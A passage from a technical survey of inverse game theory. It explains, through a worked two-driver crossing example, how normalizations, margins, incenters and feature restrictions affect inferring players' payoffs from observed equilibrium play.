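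Infeasibility is sometimes the correct result. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) gives an example in which a decision-maker minimizes a weighted sum of two costs, $4x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$, over a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 2). Both costs fall towards the origin. The point (1.7, 1.3) lies inside the disc, so the decision-maker could have reduced both costs by moving slightly closer to the origin, and only zero weights make the point optimal. Requiring the weights to sum to one excludes only zero weights, because any other nonnegative weights can be rescaled to meet the requirement, so if no solution remains, the model does not fit.

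When parameters may take either sign, an observer can check for a false rejection by running the program again with the sum set to −1. At the crossing, the second run succeeds. If both runs fail, any non-zero parameters that fit must sum to zero.

### Objectives meant to exclude constant payoffs

Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest a cure for the constant solutions in graphical games. It consists of requiring *v* ≥ 0, which loses nothing when the entries of each $c_{ixy}$ add up to zero, and choosing

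$$f(v) = \sum_o v(o)\log v(o)$$

One program proposed to avoid constant payoffs minimizes a function *f* "to maximize entropy". Minimizing *f* does maximize entropy, but entropy measures how evenly the parameters are spread, so among non-negative parameters that sum to one it is highest when they are all equal. Equal parameters satisfy every inequality in a graphical game, and *f* is strictly convex, so the program always returns the constant payoffs it was meant to avoid.

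For the crossing, dividing the benchmark payoffs by their sum of 15 gives 7/15, 0, 6/15 and 2/15, for which *f* is about −0.99 with natural logarithms. Setting every payoff to ¼ gives about −1.39, which is lower and therefore better by the program's standard.

Reversing the sign of *f* would exclude the constant solution but make the problem non-convex, because the program would be minimizing a concave function. The reversed objective would favour putting all the value on a single outcome. At the crossing, the only such payoff that fits is 1 for stopping while the other driver goes and 0 for everything else. This gives *g* = 0 and *h* = −1, which describes a driver who cares about giving way and has no reason to go when the road is clear.

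They also propose the 1-norm, the sum of absolute values, to encourage sparse parameters, meaning parameters that are mostly zero. Statisticians often use it for this purpose, but the sum-to-one condition keeps it from working here. If the parameters sum to one, their 1-norm equals 1 plus twice the total size of the negative entries, so minimizing it only discourages negative values. For non-negative parameters it is always 1, whether they are all ¼, equal to the rescaled benchmark, or zero except for a single payoff.

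Another condition in the same paper, "non-indifference", does exclude exactly the trivial payoffs. It requires that, for at least one combination of the others' actions, two of the player's own actions yield different payoffs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers use it for a harder problem, in which the observer also has to work out which players affect one another. If constant payoffs were allowed, every candidate network would fit and the problem would be easy. They prove that the problem is NP-hard under the non-indifference condition, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

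The condition is difficult to use in a solver because payoffs can satisfy it while being arbitrarily close to indifference. For example, the solver could return gains of 0.000001 and −0.000002. Since the scale is free, an observer can set one payoff difference to 1 or −1 and solve a separate linear program for each sign of each difference that might be non-zero. In the crossing example, the four programs would set *g* or *h* to 1 or −1.

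### Pinning one value

Many methods run only one of those programs. They fix one weight or payoff difference in advance, which keeps the problem convex and gives the other numbers a clear meaning relative to the fixed one. Babier and colleagues criticize this practice in inverse optimization because setting one cost to 1 rules out every non-trivial cost vector in which that cost is 0. Guessing the wrong sign is worse, as the crossing shows.

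| Constraint | Gains that fit the three-way play | Benchmark becomes | Non-trivial payoffs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*g*, *h*) has length 1 | an arc from (0, −1) to (0.71, −0.71) | (0.45, −0.89) | none |
| Absolute values of *g* and *h* sum to 1 | *g* from 0 to ½, with *h* = *g* − 1 | (⅓, −⅔) | none |
| *g* = 1 | *h* ≤ −1 | (1, −2) | those with *g* = 0 |
| *h* = −1 | *g* from 0 to 1 | (½, −1) | none |
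| *h* = 1 | none | – | all |

All five constraints exclude the trivial payoffs because they apply to the gains rather than the raw payoffs. The last row restates the condition that the weights sum to one, since $w_1 + w_2 = h$. The row with absolute values would normally be non-convex, but the inequalities already imply that $g \geq 0$ and $h \leq 0$, so it reduces to the linear equation $g - h = 1$.

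Setting *g* = 1 assumes that drivers gain from going when the road is clear, which rules out a driver who cares only about avoiding a crash. It also lets *h* be any number from −1 downwards, so the set of possible payoffs has no lower limit.

Even normalizations that lose nothing can lead to different conclusions when the observer must pick one solution. Suppose the observer makes the free gain as small as possible in absolute value. With *g* fixed at 1, this gives *h* = −1, and a driver told to stop is indifferent about obeying. With *h* fixed at −1, it gives *g* = 0, and a driver told to go is indifferent instead. Choosing the middle of the permitted range also gives results that depend on the normalization. With *h* = −1, the middle is (½, −1), which happens to have the benchmark's ratio of −2. If the absolute values must sum to 1, the middle is (¼, −¾), with a ratio of −3, even though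 the data are the same and both constraints allow the same preferences.

Setting *h* = −1 works well at the crossing because it fixes the driver's total advantage from obeying. The left-hand sides of the driver's two deviation inequalities are *g*/3 and −(*g* + *h*)/3, which add up to −*h*/3. In any game, this total is non-negative for every payoff that fits, and it is zero only if every inequality is a tie. Requiring the total to equal a positive number is a linear constraint that excludes all trivial payoffs and keeps a multiple of every fitting payoff that makes at least one inequality strict. The constraint fails when the players choose independently and use all their actions, because all the inequalities are then ties even under the true payoffs, and the program would again reject rational play.

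Inverse optimal control has a similar constraint. Rouot and Lasserre describe a normalization from earlier work that adds up the slack in the optimality conditions over all states and controls and keeps the total close to one. The cost −2*xv*, under which every path is optimal, leaves no slack and so fails this requirement, as does zero cost. Rouot and Lasserre themselves restrict the search to a chosen class of cost functions and normalize the cost in a way that suits their numerical method.

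### Centring payoffs before scaling them

Constraints on raw payoffs let constant tables through because they fix the scale before removing the non-strategic part. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, do these in the opposite order. For each combination of the others' actions, they subtract the player's average payoff over the player's own actions, and then they divide by the length of the resulting table:

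$$\hat u_i(x, a_{-i}) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big[\,u_i(x, a_{-i}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{y} u_i(y, a_{-i})\Big]$$

Here *k* is the number of the player's own actions and *Z* is the length of the table of bracketed terms.

In the benchmark, a driver's average payoff is 6.5 when the other driver stops and 1 when the other goes. After centring, going yields 0.5 when the other stops and −1 when the other goes, while stopping yields −0.5 and 1. The differences between going and stopping are still *g* = 1 and *h* = −2. Dividing the centred table by its length, about 1.58, gives a point on a circle. Two angles, one per player, therefore describe the incentives in any two-player game with two actions each and no trivial payoffs, replacing the eight numbers in the original tables. The wedge of payoffs that fit the three-way play becomes an arc of 45 degrees.

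A trivial payoff becomes zero in every cell when centred, so *Z* is zero and dividing by it is undefined. This is a problem for Marris and colleagues, who want to measure distances between games, but they can fix it by treating the length of a zero table as one. In an inverse problem it is useful, because requiring the centred table to have length one excludes every trivial payoff and loses no other preferences. The requirement does not exclude degenerate payoffs. If the two drivers choose independently, the reversed preferences (−1, 2) pass, just as the benchmark does.

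Centring by itself keeps the problem convex, because it only adds the linear constraint that a player's payoffs sum to zero over the player's own actions, whatever the others do. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) calls this the "no-leftover" property. Marris and colleagues prove that no linear transformation can remove more dimensions from the payoffs without changing the equilibria of some games. They also show that a centred table can be rebuilt from the gains from deviating. Each entry is minus the player's average gain from switching, taken over all available actions, including the current one. For instance, when both drivers go, staying put gains 0 and switching to Stop gains 2, so the average is 1 and the centred payoff is −1. The second step, scaling to length one, makes the problem non-convex again, but an observer can avoid this by using a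 linear scale such as the total advantage from obeying.

Centring is one way to choose the zero point. Another is to use the features "I move" and "collision", which give a driver who stops a payoff of 0 whatever the other driver does. Economists who study market entry often give a firm that stays out a payoff of 0 in the same way. Both choices remove all the non-strategic dimensions and preserve every incentive, but they produce different payoff levels, and neither set of levels comes from the data. Candogan and colleagues show that changing only the non-strategic part of a game can make its Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, those in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. An observer who treats the zero point as a fact about the players may therefore judge an equilibrium efficient or wasteful only because of the convention.

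### One scale for each player or one for all

Each player's payoffs can be multiplied by a different positive constant without changing the equilibria, so equilibrium behaviour does not show how strong one player's preferences are relative to another's. For example, a driver with gains of 1 and −2 obeys the same recommendations as a driver with gains of 100 and −200, and no deviation inequality contains both drivers' payoffs.

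Kuleshov and Schrijvers apply the sum-to-one condition to each player separately. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues also give each player a separate weight vector, so two drivers can value the same features differently. Setting a separate scale for each player avoids comparing the players, but it assumes that every player cares about the outcome. If one driver is indifferent between going and stopping, a separate constraint on that driver's gains excludes the driver's true payoffs.

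Suppose instead that both drivers share a single scale, so that the absolute values of all four gains, two per driver, must sum to 1. The first driver can then have gains of ⅓ and −⅔ while both of the second driver's gains are zero. This constraint allows for a driver who is truly indifferent, but it also allows a trivial explanation of a driver's behaviour even when better ones exist. The observer still cannot determine how to divide the total between the drivers, since every division fits equally well.

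A shared scale is informative only if a further assumption links the players. The observer may assume that all players have the same weights, as Kuleshov and Schrijvers do in some games where players compete for shared resources. One normalization then works for everybody, and a single weight vector must satisfy all the players' inequalities. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two payoff tables are already linked, and doubling only one would break the zero-sum condition. The observer can also express all payoffs in money, which allows adding them up across players but treats a euro as equally valuable to each of them.

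## Requiring the observed actions to be strictly better

Fixing the scale and zero point can exclude the trivial payoffs, but it gives no basis for choosing among the rest. It also allows payoffs that leave the players indifferent between actions. A margin addresses both problems. The observer replaces the zero on the right-hand side of each deviation inequality with a positive number, so every action a player takes must beat every alternative by at least that amount. The approach began with single agents. In games, the joint play determines whether any payoffs can satisfy the stricter inequalities.

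### Margins for a single agent

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell already had to deal with the fact that zero reward makes any behaviour optimal. According to Martin's lecture slides on the method, they look for rewards that maximize the gap between the best and second-best actions. Doubling all the rewards doubles the gap, so they cap the size of the rewards. They also penalize large rewards because they consider small ones more natural.

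Ng and Russell add up the gaps over all states, which can leave some of them at zero. To see this at the crossing, treat each recommendation as a state and limit *g* and *h* to sizes of at most 1. A driver told to go gains *g* by obeying. A driver told to stop gains −(*g* + *h*)/2, because the other driver is equally likely to stop or go. The two gaps add up to (*g* − *h*)/2. For payoffs that fit the three-way play, the sizes of *g* and *h* add up to *g* − *h*, so with a penalty of λ per unit of size the objective is

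$$\left(\tfrac12 - \lambda\right)(g - h).$$

If λ is below ½, the best choice is *g* = 1 and *h* = −1, which leaves a driver who is told to stop indifferent about obeying. If λ is above ½, the best choice is *g* = *h* = 0, which the method was supposed to exclude. Requiring every gap to be at least some positive minimum avoids both results.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, impose such a minimum on route planning for outdoor robots. An expert marks a path on a map with features such as elevation, slope and vegetation, and the program looks for weights that make this path the best one. In its simplest form, it solves

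$$\text{minimize } \tfrac12\|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot f(\hat y) \;\ge\; w\cdot f(y) + L(y) \ \text{ for every path } y.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the expert's path, $f(y)$ is the sum of the features along path *y*, and $L(y)$ is a loss, such as the number of places on *y* that the expert's path does not visit. With this loss, a path that visits fifty such places must be worse than the expert's path by at least 50. Zero weights violate the constraint if any path has a positive loss.

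Ratliff and colleagues want very bad paths to look much less attractive than the expert's, which they regard as a form of robustness. In their experiments, the same program learned to keep to the road from one example path and to travel more covertly from another, and each behavior carried over to a different part of the map. They also suggest raising the loss at places that a designer considers poor choices. That can be useful for a robot, but in an inverse problem it would add the observer's own preferences to the ones inferred from the data.

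For a game, the simplest version minimizes the size of a player's payoff *u* subject to $D_{xy}(u) \ge 1$ for every action *x* that the player takes and every other action *y*. The margin $M(u)$ is the smallest of the values $D_{xy}(u)$. The solution also has the largest margin among all payoffs of the same size. To see why, suppose that the solution *u* has size *s* and that another payoff *v* of size *s* has a larger margin, so that $M(v) > M(u) \ge 1$. Since each $D_{xy}$ is linear, dividing *v* by $M(v)$ gives a payoff with a margin of 1, which satisfies the constraints. But its size is $s/M(v)$, which is less than *s*, so *u* could not have been the solution.

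At the crossing, the constraints are *g*/3 ≥ 1 and −(*g* + *h*)/3 ≥ 1. The smallest gains in absolute value that satisfy them are *g* = 3 and *h* = −6, whose absolute values sum to 9. Dividing by 9 gives (⅓, −⅔), which satisfies both inequalities with a margin of 1/9. No other gains whose absolute values sum to 1 give both a larger margin. Choosing a margin of 2 instead of 1 would only double the payoffs.

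The equivalence makes the problem easier to solve, because minimizing the length of the payoffs gives a convex problem, whereas fixing it does not. If the observer minimizes the Euclidean length of the raw payoff table, the solution contains no non-strategic part, because that part would add length without increasing any margin. The observer therefore needs no separate constraint to centre the payoffs.

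### When strict incentives are possible

Let $p_x$ be the distribution of the other players' actions when player $i$ takes action $x$. There is a payoff for player $i$ that makes each action they take strictly better than every alternative if and only if no two of the actions they take have the same $p_x$.

Suppose first that two of the player's actions come with the same distribution of the other players' actions. As with independent play, the two inequalities then compare the same expected payoffs in opposite directions, so they cannot both be strict. *On the Dimensions of Correlated Equilibrium Polytopes of Generic Games* (Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal, 2026) makes the same observation for known payoffs, where both inequalities must hold with equality at any such correlated equilibrium.

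Now suppose that the distributions are all different. The following payoff provides strict incentives:

$$u(x, a_{-i}) = 2\,p_x(a_{-i}) - \|p_x\|^2,$$

where $\|p_x\|^2$ is the sum of the squared probabilities in $p_x$. A player told to take *x* expects $2\|p_x\|^2 - \|p_x\|^2 = \|p_x\|^2$ from obeying and $2\,p_x\cdot p_y - \|p_y\|^2$ from switching to *y*. The difference is

$$\|p_x\|^2 - 2\,p_x\cdot p_y + \|p_y\|^2 = \|p_x - p_y\|^2.$$

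The margin is therefore the squared distance between the two distributions, which is positive because they differ. An action that never occurs in the data can have a payoff of 0 throughout, since obeying then yields $\|p_x\|^2$ more.

A driver at the crossing who goes always meets a driver who stops, so the other driver's probabilities of Stop and Go are (1, 0). For a driver who stops, they are (½, ½). The formula gives a driver who goes 1 if the other stops and −1 if the other goes, and gives a driver who stops ½ in either case. The gains are therefore *g* = ½ and *h* = −1½. Obeying either recommendation is better than disobeying it by ½ on average, which is the squared distance between the two distributions.

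Such a payoff can also turn ties into strict preferences. Draisma and colleagues prove that, for any correlated equilibrium of any game, some payoffs arbitrarily close to the original ones make every incentive strict, except between actions with the same conditional distribution. Linearity gives a short proof in an inverse problem, since the observer can add a small multiple of the payoff above to any rationalizing payoff. The UPC payoffs, with gains of (1, −1), leave a driver indifferent about stopping. Adding a hundredth of the payoff just calculated changes the gains to (1.005, −1.015), so the driver strictly prefers to stop.

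Requiring only a positive margin therefore excludes little more than the boundary of the rationalizing set. To exclude more, the observer must require a margin that is large relative to the payoffs, and the equilibrium condition does not determine how large.

Independent play never allows a margin if a player uses more than one action, but most correlated play does. With two drivers who each use both actions, the conditional distributions coincide only if

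$$\sigma(\text{Go},\text{Go})\,\sigma(\text{Stop},\text{Stop}) = \sigma(\text{Go},\text{Stop})\,\sigma(\text{Stop},\text{Go}),$$

and an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities breaks this equality.

Requiring a margin therefore does little to make the theory testable. Suppose that the drivers crash a third of the time and that otherwise exactly one of them goes, each equally often. The formula gives *g* = 1½ and *h* = −½, so obeying either recommendation is again better by ½. A driver told to go has an even chance of crashing, yet strictly prefers to go. When payoffs are unrestricted, the requirement rejects only play in which two of a player's actions come with exactly the same distribution of the other players' actions, which includes ordinary mixed Nash equilibria.

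Sampling error makes this worse, because independent choices rarely look exactly independent in a finite record. If each driver independently goes a third of the time, the expected number of crashes in 900 crossings is 100. Suppose the record shows 90 crashes, although each driver went exactly 300 times. Drivers who went met a stopping driver 70% of the time, and drivers who stopped met one 65% of the time. If the margin is the expected gain from obeying a recommendation and the absolute gains sum to 1, the largest margin occurs at *g* = 0.325 and *h* = −0.675, close to the benchmark's ratio of −2.

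With 110 crashes instead of 90, the solution is *g* = −0.342 and *h* = 0.658, which describes drivers who would rather crash than give way. Differences of ten crashes are ordinary chance variation, so the sign of the inferred preferences depends on chance. The only warning is the small margin, which is 0.025 in both cases, whereas the three-way play allows a margin of 0.25 on the same scale.

### The same condition in peer prediction

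Research on honest reviewing uses the same mathematics to design payoffs rather than infer them. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, consider people who rate a product whose quality nobody can verify. Each rater has a private impression, called a signal, and reports it to a central system that awards payments. Without payments, as in a game where all payoffs are zero, every reporting strategy is an equilibrium, including honest reporting, but none is strict.

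Rewarding agreement does not solve the problem. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a rater has a favourable experience with probability 0.85 if it is good and 0.45 if it is bad. After an unfavourable experience, a rater still believes the next rater will have a favourable one with probability 0.54, so a rater rewarded only for agreement would lie.

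Their method scores a report by how well it predicts another rater's report. The system works out what someone with the reported signal would expect the other rater to report, then applies a scoring rule that gives the highest expected score to accurate probabilities. A favourable report implies a probability of 0.71 that the next will also be favourable. Under a logarithmic rule, the disappointed rater expects a score of −0.69 from honesty and −0.75 from lying, if the other rater is honest.

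Miller and colleagues include among their scoring rules the quadratic rule, which pays twice the probability assigned to what happens, minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This is the payoff used in the proof, with a signal in place of a recommendation and a report in place of an action. They also use the same condition, which they call stochastic relevance and which requires different signals to imply different beliefs about another rater's signal. They show that in their model the condition fails only by coincidence.

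With several raters, two signals may imply the same beliefs about each of the other raters separately but different beliefs about all of them jointly. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, define stochastic relevance using the joint beliefs, which are also the ones that matter in a game. They prove that payments can make honest reporting of signals a strict equilibrium if and only if this condition holds. It is necessary because if two signals lead to identical beliefs about everyone else, the same reports are optimal after either, whatever the payments.

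The result helps someone who designs payments, because nearly every pattern of signals allows strict incentives for honesty. But this generality is a problem for an observer who wants to infer payoffs, because nearly every pattern of play has some payoff that would make obedience strictly optimal, whether or not the players have it.

### Four ways to measure the largest margin

When a margin is possible, the observer can select the payoff that makes it as large as possible. The payoff selected depends on the units of the margin. The left-hand side of a deviation inequality is the gain from obeying a recommendation, weighted by how often the recommendation occurs. Dividing by that frequency gives the conditional gain, which a player expects after receiving the recommendation. For a driver told to go, the weighted gain is *g*/3 and the conditional gain is *g*. For a driver told to stop, the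 weighted gain is −(*g* + *h*)/3 and the conditional gain is −(*g* + *h*)/2.

With weighted gains, a rare recommendation needs a larger conditional gain to reach the same margin. One that comes once in a thousand crossings needs a conditional gain 500 times as large as one that comes half the time. Using conditional gains removes this difference, but it gives a rare action as much influence as a common one, even though the rare action's conditional distribution is hard to estimate.

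A third approach looks at the geometry of the rationalizing set. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues define the incenter as the direction whose smallest angle to the boundary of the cone is as large as possible. To find it, the observer divides each inequality by the length of its vector of coefficients, so that its left-hand side measures distance from the corresponding boundary. If $c_{xy}$ is that vector for $D_{xy}$ and *w* contains the unknown parameters, the problem is

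$$\text{maximize } r \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{xy}(w) \ge r\,\|c_{xy}\|, \qquad \|w\|_2 = 1.$$

If the cone has an interior, a convex program that fixes *r* at 1 and minimizes the length of *w* gives the same direction. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that replacing $\|c_{xy}\|$ with a count of the differences between decisions leads to maximum margin planning when features are linear in the decision.

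Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues interpret the incenter as the preference most robust to errors in the data, since each observation contributes some of the cone's boundaries and the incenter is as far as possible from the nearest one. An older alternative, the circumcenter, minimizes the largest angle to any preference in the cone. It guards against an adversary who chooses the true preferences after seeing the estimate. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that evaluating this worst case is NP-hard in general, and that the definition does not readily extend to data that no preference fits exactly. In a flat wedge such as the one at the crossing, both centres lie on the line that bisects the angle.

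Angles depend on the choice of coordinates. The crossing has one wedge in *g* and *h* and another in the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, where the conditions are $w_1 \ge 0$ and $2w_1 + w_2 \le 0$. The two wedges contain the same preferences but have different centres. All the solutions in the table are rescaled so that |*g*| + |*h*| = 1.

| Quantity to maximize | Expressions that must be equal | *g* | *h* | *h*/*g* |
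|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest conditional gain | *g* and −(*g* + *h*)/2 | 0.250 | −0.750 | −3.00 |
| Smallest gain weighted by probability | *g*/3 and −(*g* + *h*)/3 | 0.333 | −0.667 | −2.00 |
| Angle to the boundary, in *g* and *h* | *g* and −(*g* + *h*)/√2 | 0.293 | −0.707 | −2.41 |
| Angle to the boundary, in $w_1$ and $w_2$ | $w_1$ and −(2$w_1$ + $w_2$)/√5 | 0.236 | −0.764 | −3.24 |

All four solutions make following either recommendation strictly better than deviating, but they differ in how bad it is to go when the other driver also goes. The weighted margin reproduces the benchmark only because both weighted gains happen to equal ⅓ in the benchmark.

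Two of the other rows correspond to scoring rules. The quadratic rule gives gains of ½ and −1½, a positive multiple of the first row. The spherical rule, which Miller and colleagues also list, divides each probability by the length of the distribution. For the crossing, it gives *g* = 1 − 0.707 and *h* = −0.707, which is the third row. Both rules reward accuracy and are applied to the same beliefs, but they assign different values to small differences in accuracy.

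Changing the units of a feature can move the answer further than any of these choices. Suppose that the observer records a collision as 10 instead of 1, perhaps because the feature now measures damage. A collision weight one tenth as large would then describe the same driver. But the incenter now has *h* = −11.2*g*, which becomes *g* = 0.082 and *h* = −0.918 after rescaling. The data and the available preferences have not changed, but the same dislike of collisions now adds less to the length of the weight vector.

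### The incenter in price and quantity competition

*Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the incenter to games in which players, such as firms setting prices, choose from a continuous range. It assumes the observed actions form a Nash equilibrium and each player's utility is a weighted sum of known functions. At an equilibrium, no permitted change in a player's own action can increase that player's utility to first order. This condition is linear in the unknown weights, so the weights that satisfy it again form a cone. The condition also applies to games with many players and to observations made under different economic circumstances.

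When players choose from a continuous range of actions, there are infinitely many alternatives, each with its own inequality. Cui and colleagues therefore replace the constraints with a loss that measures the worst violation for each observation. They minimize the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. This also lets the method handle players who only come close to an equilibrium.

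Cui and colleagues test the incenter on two simulated markets. In the first, two firms set prices, and each firm's demand depends on both prices and on outside conditions. In the second, a form of Cournot competition, three firms choose how much to produce. For each market, the researchers draw 50 random sets of true parameters, and for each set they compute 500 equilibria for training and another 500 for testing. They compare the incenter with an earlier method based on inverse optimization, a method that accepts any parameters in the cone, and random parameters.

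| Market | Measure | Incenter with added structure | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price competition | Mean parameter error | 0.663 | 0.979 |
| Cournot competition | Mean parameter error | 0.562 | 1.089 |
| Cournot competition | Mean error in predicted quantities | 1.245 | 3.203 |

The parameter error is the distance between the true and estimated vectors after normalization. Between vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.663 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees, and 0.979 to about 59 degrees. The improvement is substantial, but even with 500 simulated equilibria the estimates still differ noticeably from the true vector.

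These results reflect both the choice of the centre and extra assumptions. The version in the table also requires the game to be monotone, a condition on how the players' marginal utilities respond to everyone's actions. If this condition holds strictly, the game has at most one Nash equilibrium. In price competition, this version also assumes that each firm's utility is concave in its own price and fixes the sum of the two coefficients for the effect of each firm's price on the other's demand.

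Cui and colleagues also test the incenter without the added structure. It beats all the comparison methods on both measures in both markets, so choosing the centre seems to help by itself. Its parameter errors are larger than those of the structured version, and Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to monotonicity. The gap between 0.663 and 0.979 is therefore larger than the benefit of centring alone.

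The simulations also favour the extra assumptions. In price competition, the coefficients on a firm's own price average −1.2 and −1, and those on the rival's price average 0.5 and 0.3. A game with these average values is monotone, so the structured method assumes something true of a typical test case. The experiments show how much correct assumptions can help, but they do not test what happens when firms violate them.

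Cui and colleagues also simulate traffic on the road network of Sioux Falls, which they model with 76 links. Both versions of the incenter clearly outperform random parameters there. The other comparison methods are impractical at this scale because even two traffic levels per link would give 2⁷⁶ combinations to check.

Continuous choices also limit how literally one can read the margin. A firm whose price lies strictly between the lowest and highest permitted prices could raise or lower it, so the first-order condition must hold in both directions and the firm's marginal profit must be exactly zero. The cone of fitting parameters then has no interior, and even the true parameters could not satisfy a strict version of the condition. Independent mixed play has the same problem. Minimizing the loss still gives an answer, but by weighing violations against one another rather than by finding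 the centre of a set of exact fits.

### The assumption that incentives are strong

Choosing the largest margin favours payoffs under which players would lose as much as possible by deviating, relative to the size of those payoffs. Equilibrium requires only that they would not gain. The stronger assumption can be reasonable, because people may follow a recommendation more reliably when they would lose a lot by disobeying, and strict incentives remain strict under small errors in σ. But in some ordinary situations the true incentives are weak.

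One arises when somebody has designed the signal well. Suppose a traffic engineer knows the benchmark payoffs and wants to maximize the drivers' average payoff. Both drivers do well when both stop, so the engineer has them both stop as often as their incentives allow. In the best correlated equilibrium, both stop half the time and each goes alone a quarter of the time. Each driver averages 5.25, compared with 5 under the three-way play. A driver told to stop now expects the other to stop with probability ⅔, so the expected gain from going is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2) = 0, and the driver is indifferent between stopping and going.

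An observer who does not know this and maximizes the smallest conditional gain would infer *g* = 1/6 and *h* = −5/6, so the estimated ratio *h*/*g* is −5 when the true ratio is −2. The observer has mistaken an efficient signal for a strong dislike of meeting another moving driver. More data would not correct the error, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities.

The same problem appears whenever a designer optimizes subject to incentive constraints. The designer can usually raise the objective until some constraint binds, so the players' true payoffs lie on the edge of the rationalizing set. A method that selects the centre of that set will then miss them.

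Allowing violations of the margin, as Ratliff and colleagues do, keeps the program feasible but does not remove the assumption. Consider again the drivers who independently go a third of the time. Let *m* be the expected gain from going, which is zero under their true payoffs. If the observer requires a margin of 1 at each crossing and charges for every shortfall, the average shortfall is

$$\tfrac13\max(0,\,1-m) + \tfrac23\max(0,\,1+m).$$

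The total shortfall is 1 under the true payoffs but only ⅔ at *m* = −1. If shortfalls are penalized heavily enough, the program therefore returns payoffs under which the drivers strictly prefer to stop, and every crossing at which they go counts as a mistake. If the drivers went half the time instead, both terms would have a weight of ½, and the total would be 1 for every *m* between −1 and 1. The solution would then be the smallest payoffs available, which are zero.

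## Restricting payoffs to known features

Requiring a margin ensures strong incentives but does not restrict the form of the payoffs. An observer who knows roughly what the players care about can instead restrict the form, allowing only payoffs built from a short list of features, a known formula or a bounded set of parameters. Barbara and colleagues count low-dimensional payoff families among the usual remedies for the ambiguity of the inverse problem. Such a restriction can rule out most of the payoffs that fit, but it often still allows zero payoffs, and the choice of features can determine which motive the observer infers.

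### What a restriction removes

If a player's payoff is a weighted sum of known features, the possible payoffs form a linear subspace. The rationalizing set shrinks to the part of the cone inside that subspace. It still contains the zero payoff, however few features there are, because setting every weight to zero gives zero payoffs.

The reduction can be large. In the graphical games of Kuleshov and Schrijvers, a player with *k* neighbours has $t^{k+1}$ payoffs instead of $t^n$, where *n* is the number of players and *t* is the number of actions each has. Their congestion games have one weight for each combination of road and number of users. If each of the four routes in the seven-driver game were a single road, 4 × 7 = 28 weights would replace a table of 16,384 payoffs.

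Giving all 28 weights the same value still produces a constant payoff, but this is now the only trivial direction, compared with 4,096 in the full table. The other 27 dimensions affect the drivers' choices, and only 12 inequalities constrain them. So whatever the drivers did, some non-trivial weights turn all 12 inequalities into ties. The data can refute the model only if fewer than 12 dimensions of the weights affect choices.

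Bounding the parameters does not necessarily rule out zero payoffs. Barbara and colleagues keep every payoff between −1 and 1, which limits their size but allows them all to be zero. Goktas and colleagues require the parameter set to be compact and convex, meaning that it is closed and bounded and contains every point between any two of its members. Such a set may contain zero. If it does not, it must lie on one side of some flat boundary through zero, so the observer has assumed the sign of some weighted sum of the parameters. Requiring the feature weights to sum to one is an example, and at the crossing that assumption had the wrong sign for "I move" and "collision".

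### A test that needs no data

An observer can find the trivial weights before collecting any data. Pick one of the player's actions, $x_0$, as a reference. For every other action *y* and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions, write down how much each feature changes when the player alone switches from $x_0$ to *y*:

$$\big(\theta_{i,1}(y,a_{-i})-\theta_{i,1}(x_0,a_{-i}),\ \dots,\ \theta_{i,K}(y,a_{-i})-\theta_{i,K}(x_0,a_{-i})\big).$$

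These rows form a matrix Δ. Multiplying a row by the weights *w* gives the change in payoff from that switch, so Δ*w* = 0 exactly when the player's own action never changes the payoff. The trivial weights are therefore those with Δ*w* = 0, whatever the data.

If the rank of Δ equals the number of features, only zero weights are trivial, and any constraint that excludes zero weights excludes every trivial payoff. If the rank is lower, the number of independent trivial directions equals the number of features minus the rank. The observer can then drop features until the rank equals the number that remain. If dropping them doesn't lower the rank of Δ, the model can still express all the incentives it could before.

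Some standard models fail the test by design. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study firms that decide repeatedly whether to serve a market. The payoff features describe only rivals' actions, such as the number of active rivals, but their weights may differ with the firm's own action. If the weights are the same for every own action, the firm's current choice doesn't affect its current payoff. In a one-period game, no record of play could reveal such a payoff. With many periods, today's choice affects tomorrow's market conditions, but the payoff still can't be detected if its average over the rivals' behaviour is the same under all market conditions.

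Passing the test does not guarantee that the data determine the weights. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study two-player zero-sum games in which players choose better actions more often but not always. They use a related matrix, whose rows are feature differences averaged over the opponent's observed play, and prove that the weights are unique if and only if this matrix has full rank. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) builds the same matrix for an observer who does not know how noisy the players' choices are.

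Averaging can lower the matrix's rank but cannot raise it, so features that fail the data-free test also fail after averaging, and features that pass it may fail too. At the crossing, a driver's matrix has one row for the other driver stopping and one for the other driver going. If the drivers choose independently, averaging merges these rows into one, which leaves a single equation that cannot determine two weights.

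### Four feature lists for the crossing

The table shows the results of the data-free test for four lists of features, with Stop as the reference action. It also shows which weights fit the three-way play.

| Features | Change from Stop to Go, other stops | Change from Stop to Go, other goes | Trivial weights | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I move", "collision" | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | only zero | $w_1 \ge 0$, $2w_1 + w_2 \le 0$ |
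| The same plus "the other driver moves" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, any number) | the same, with any $w_3$ |
| "Collision" | 0 | 1 | only zero | zero or negative |
| "I move" | 1 | 1 | only zero | only zero |

"I move" and "collision" can express every pair of gains, so the drivers' behaviour could never refute this list.

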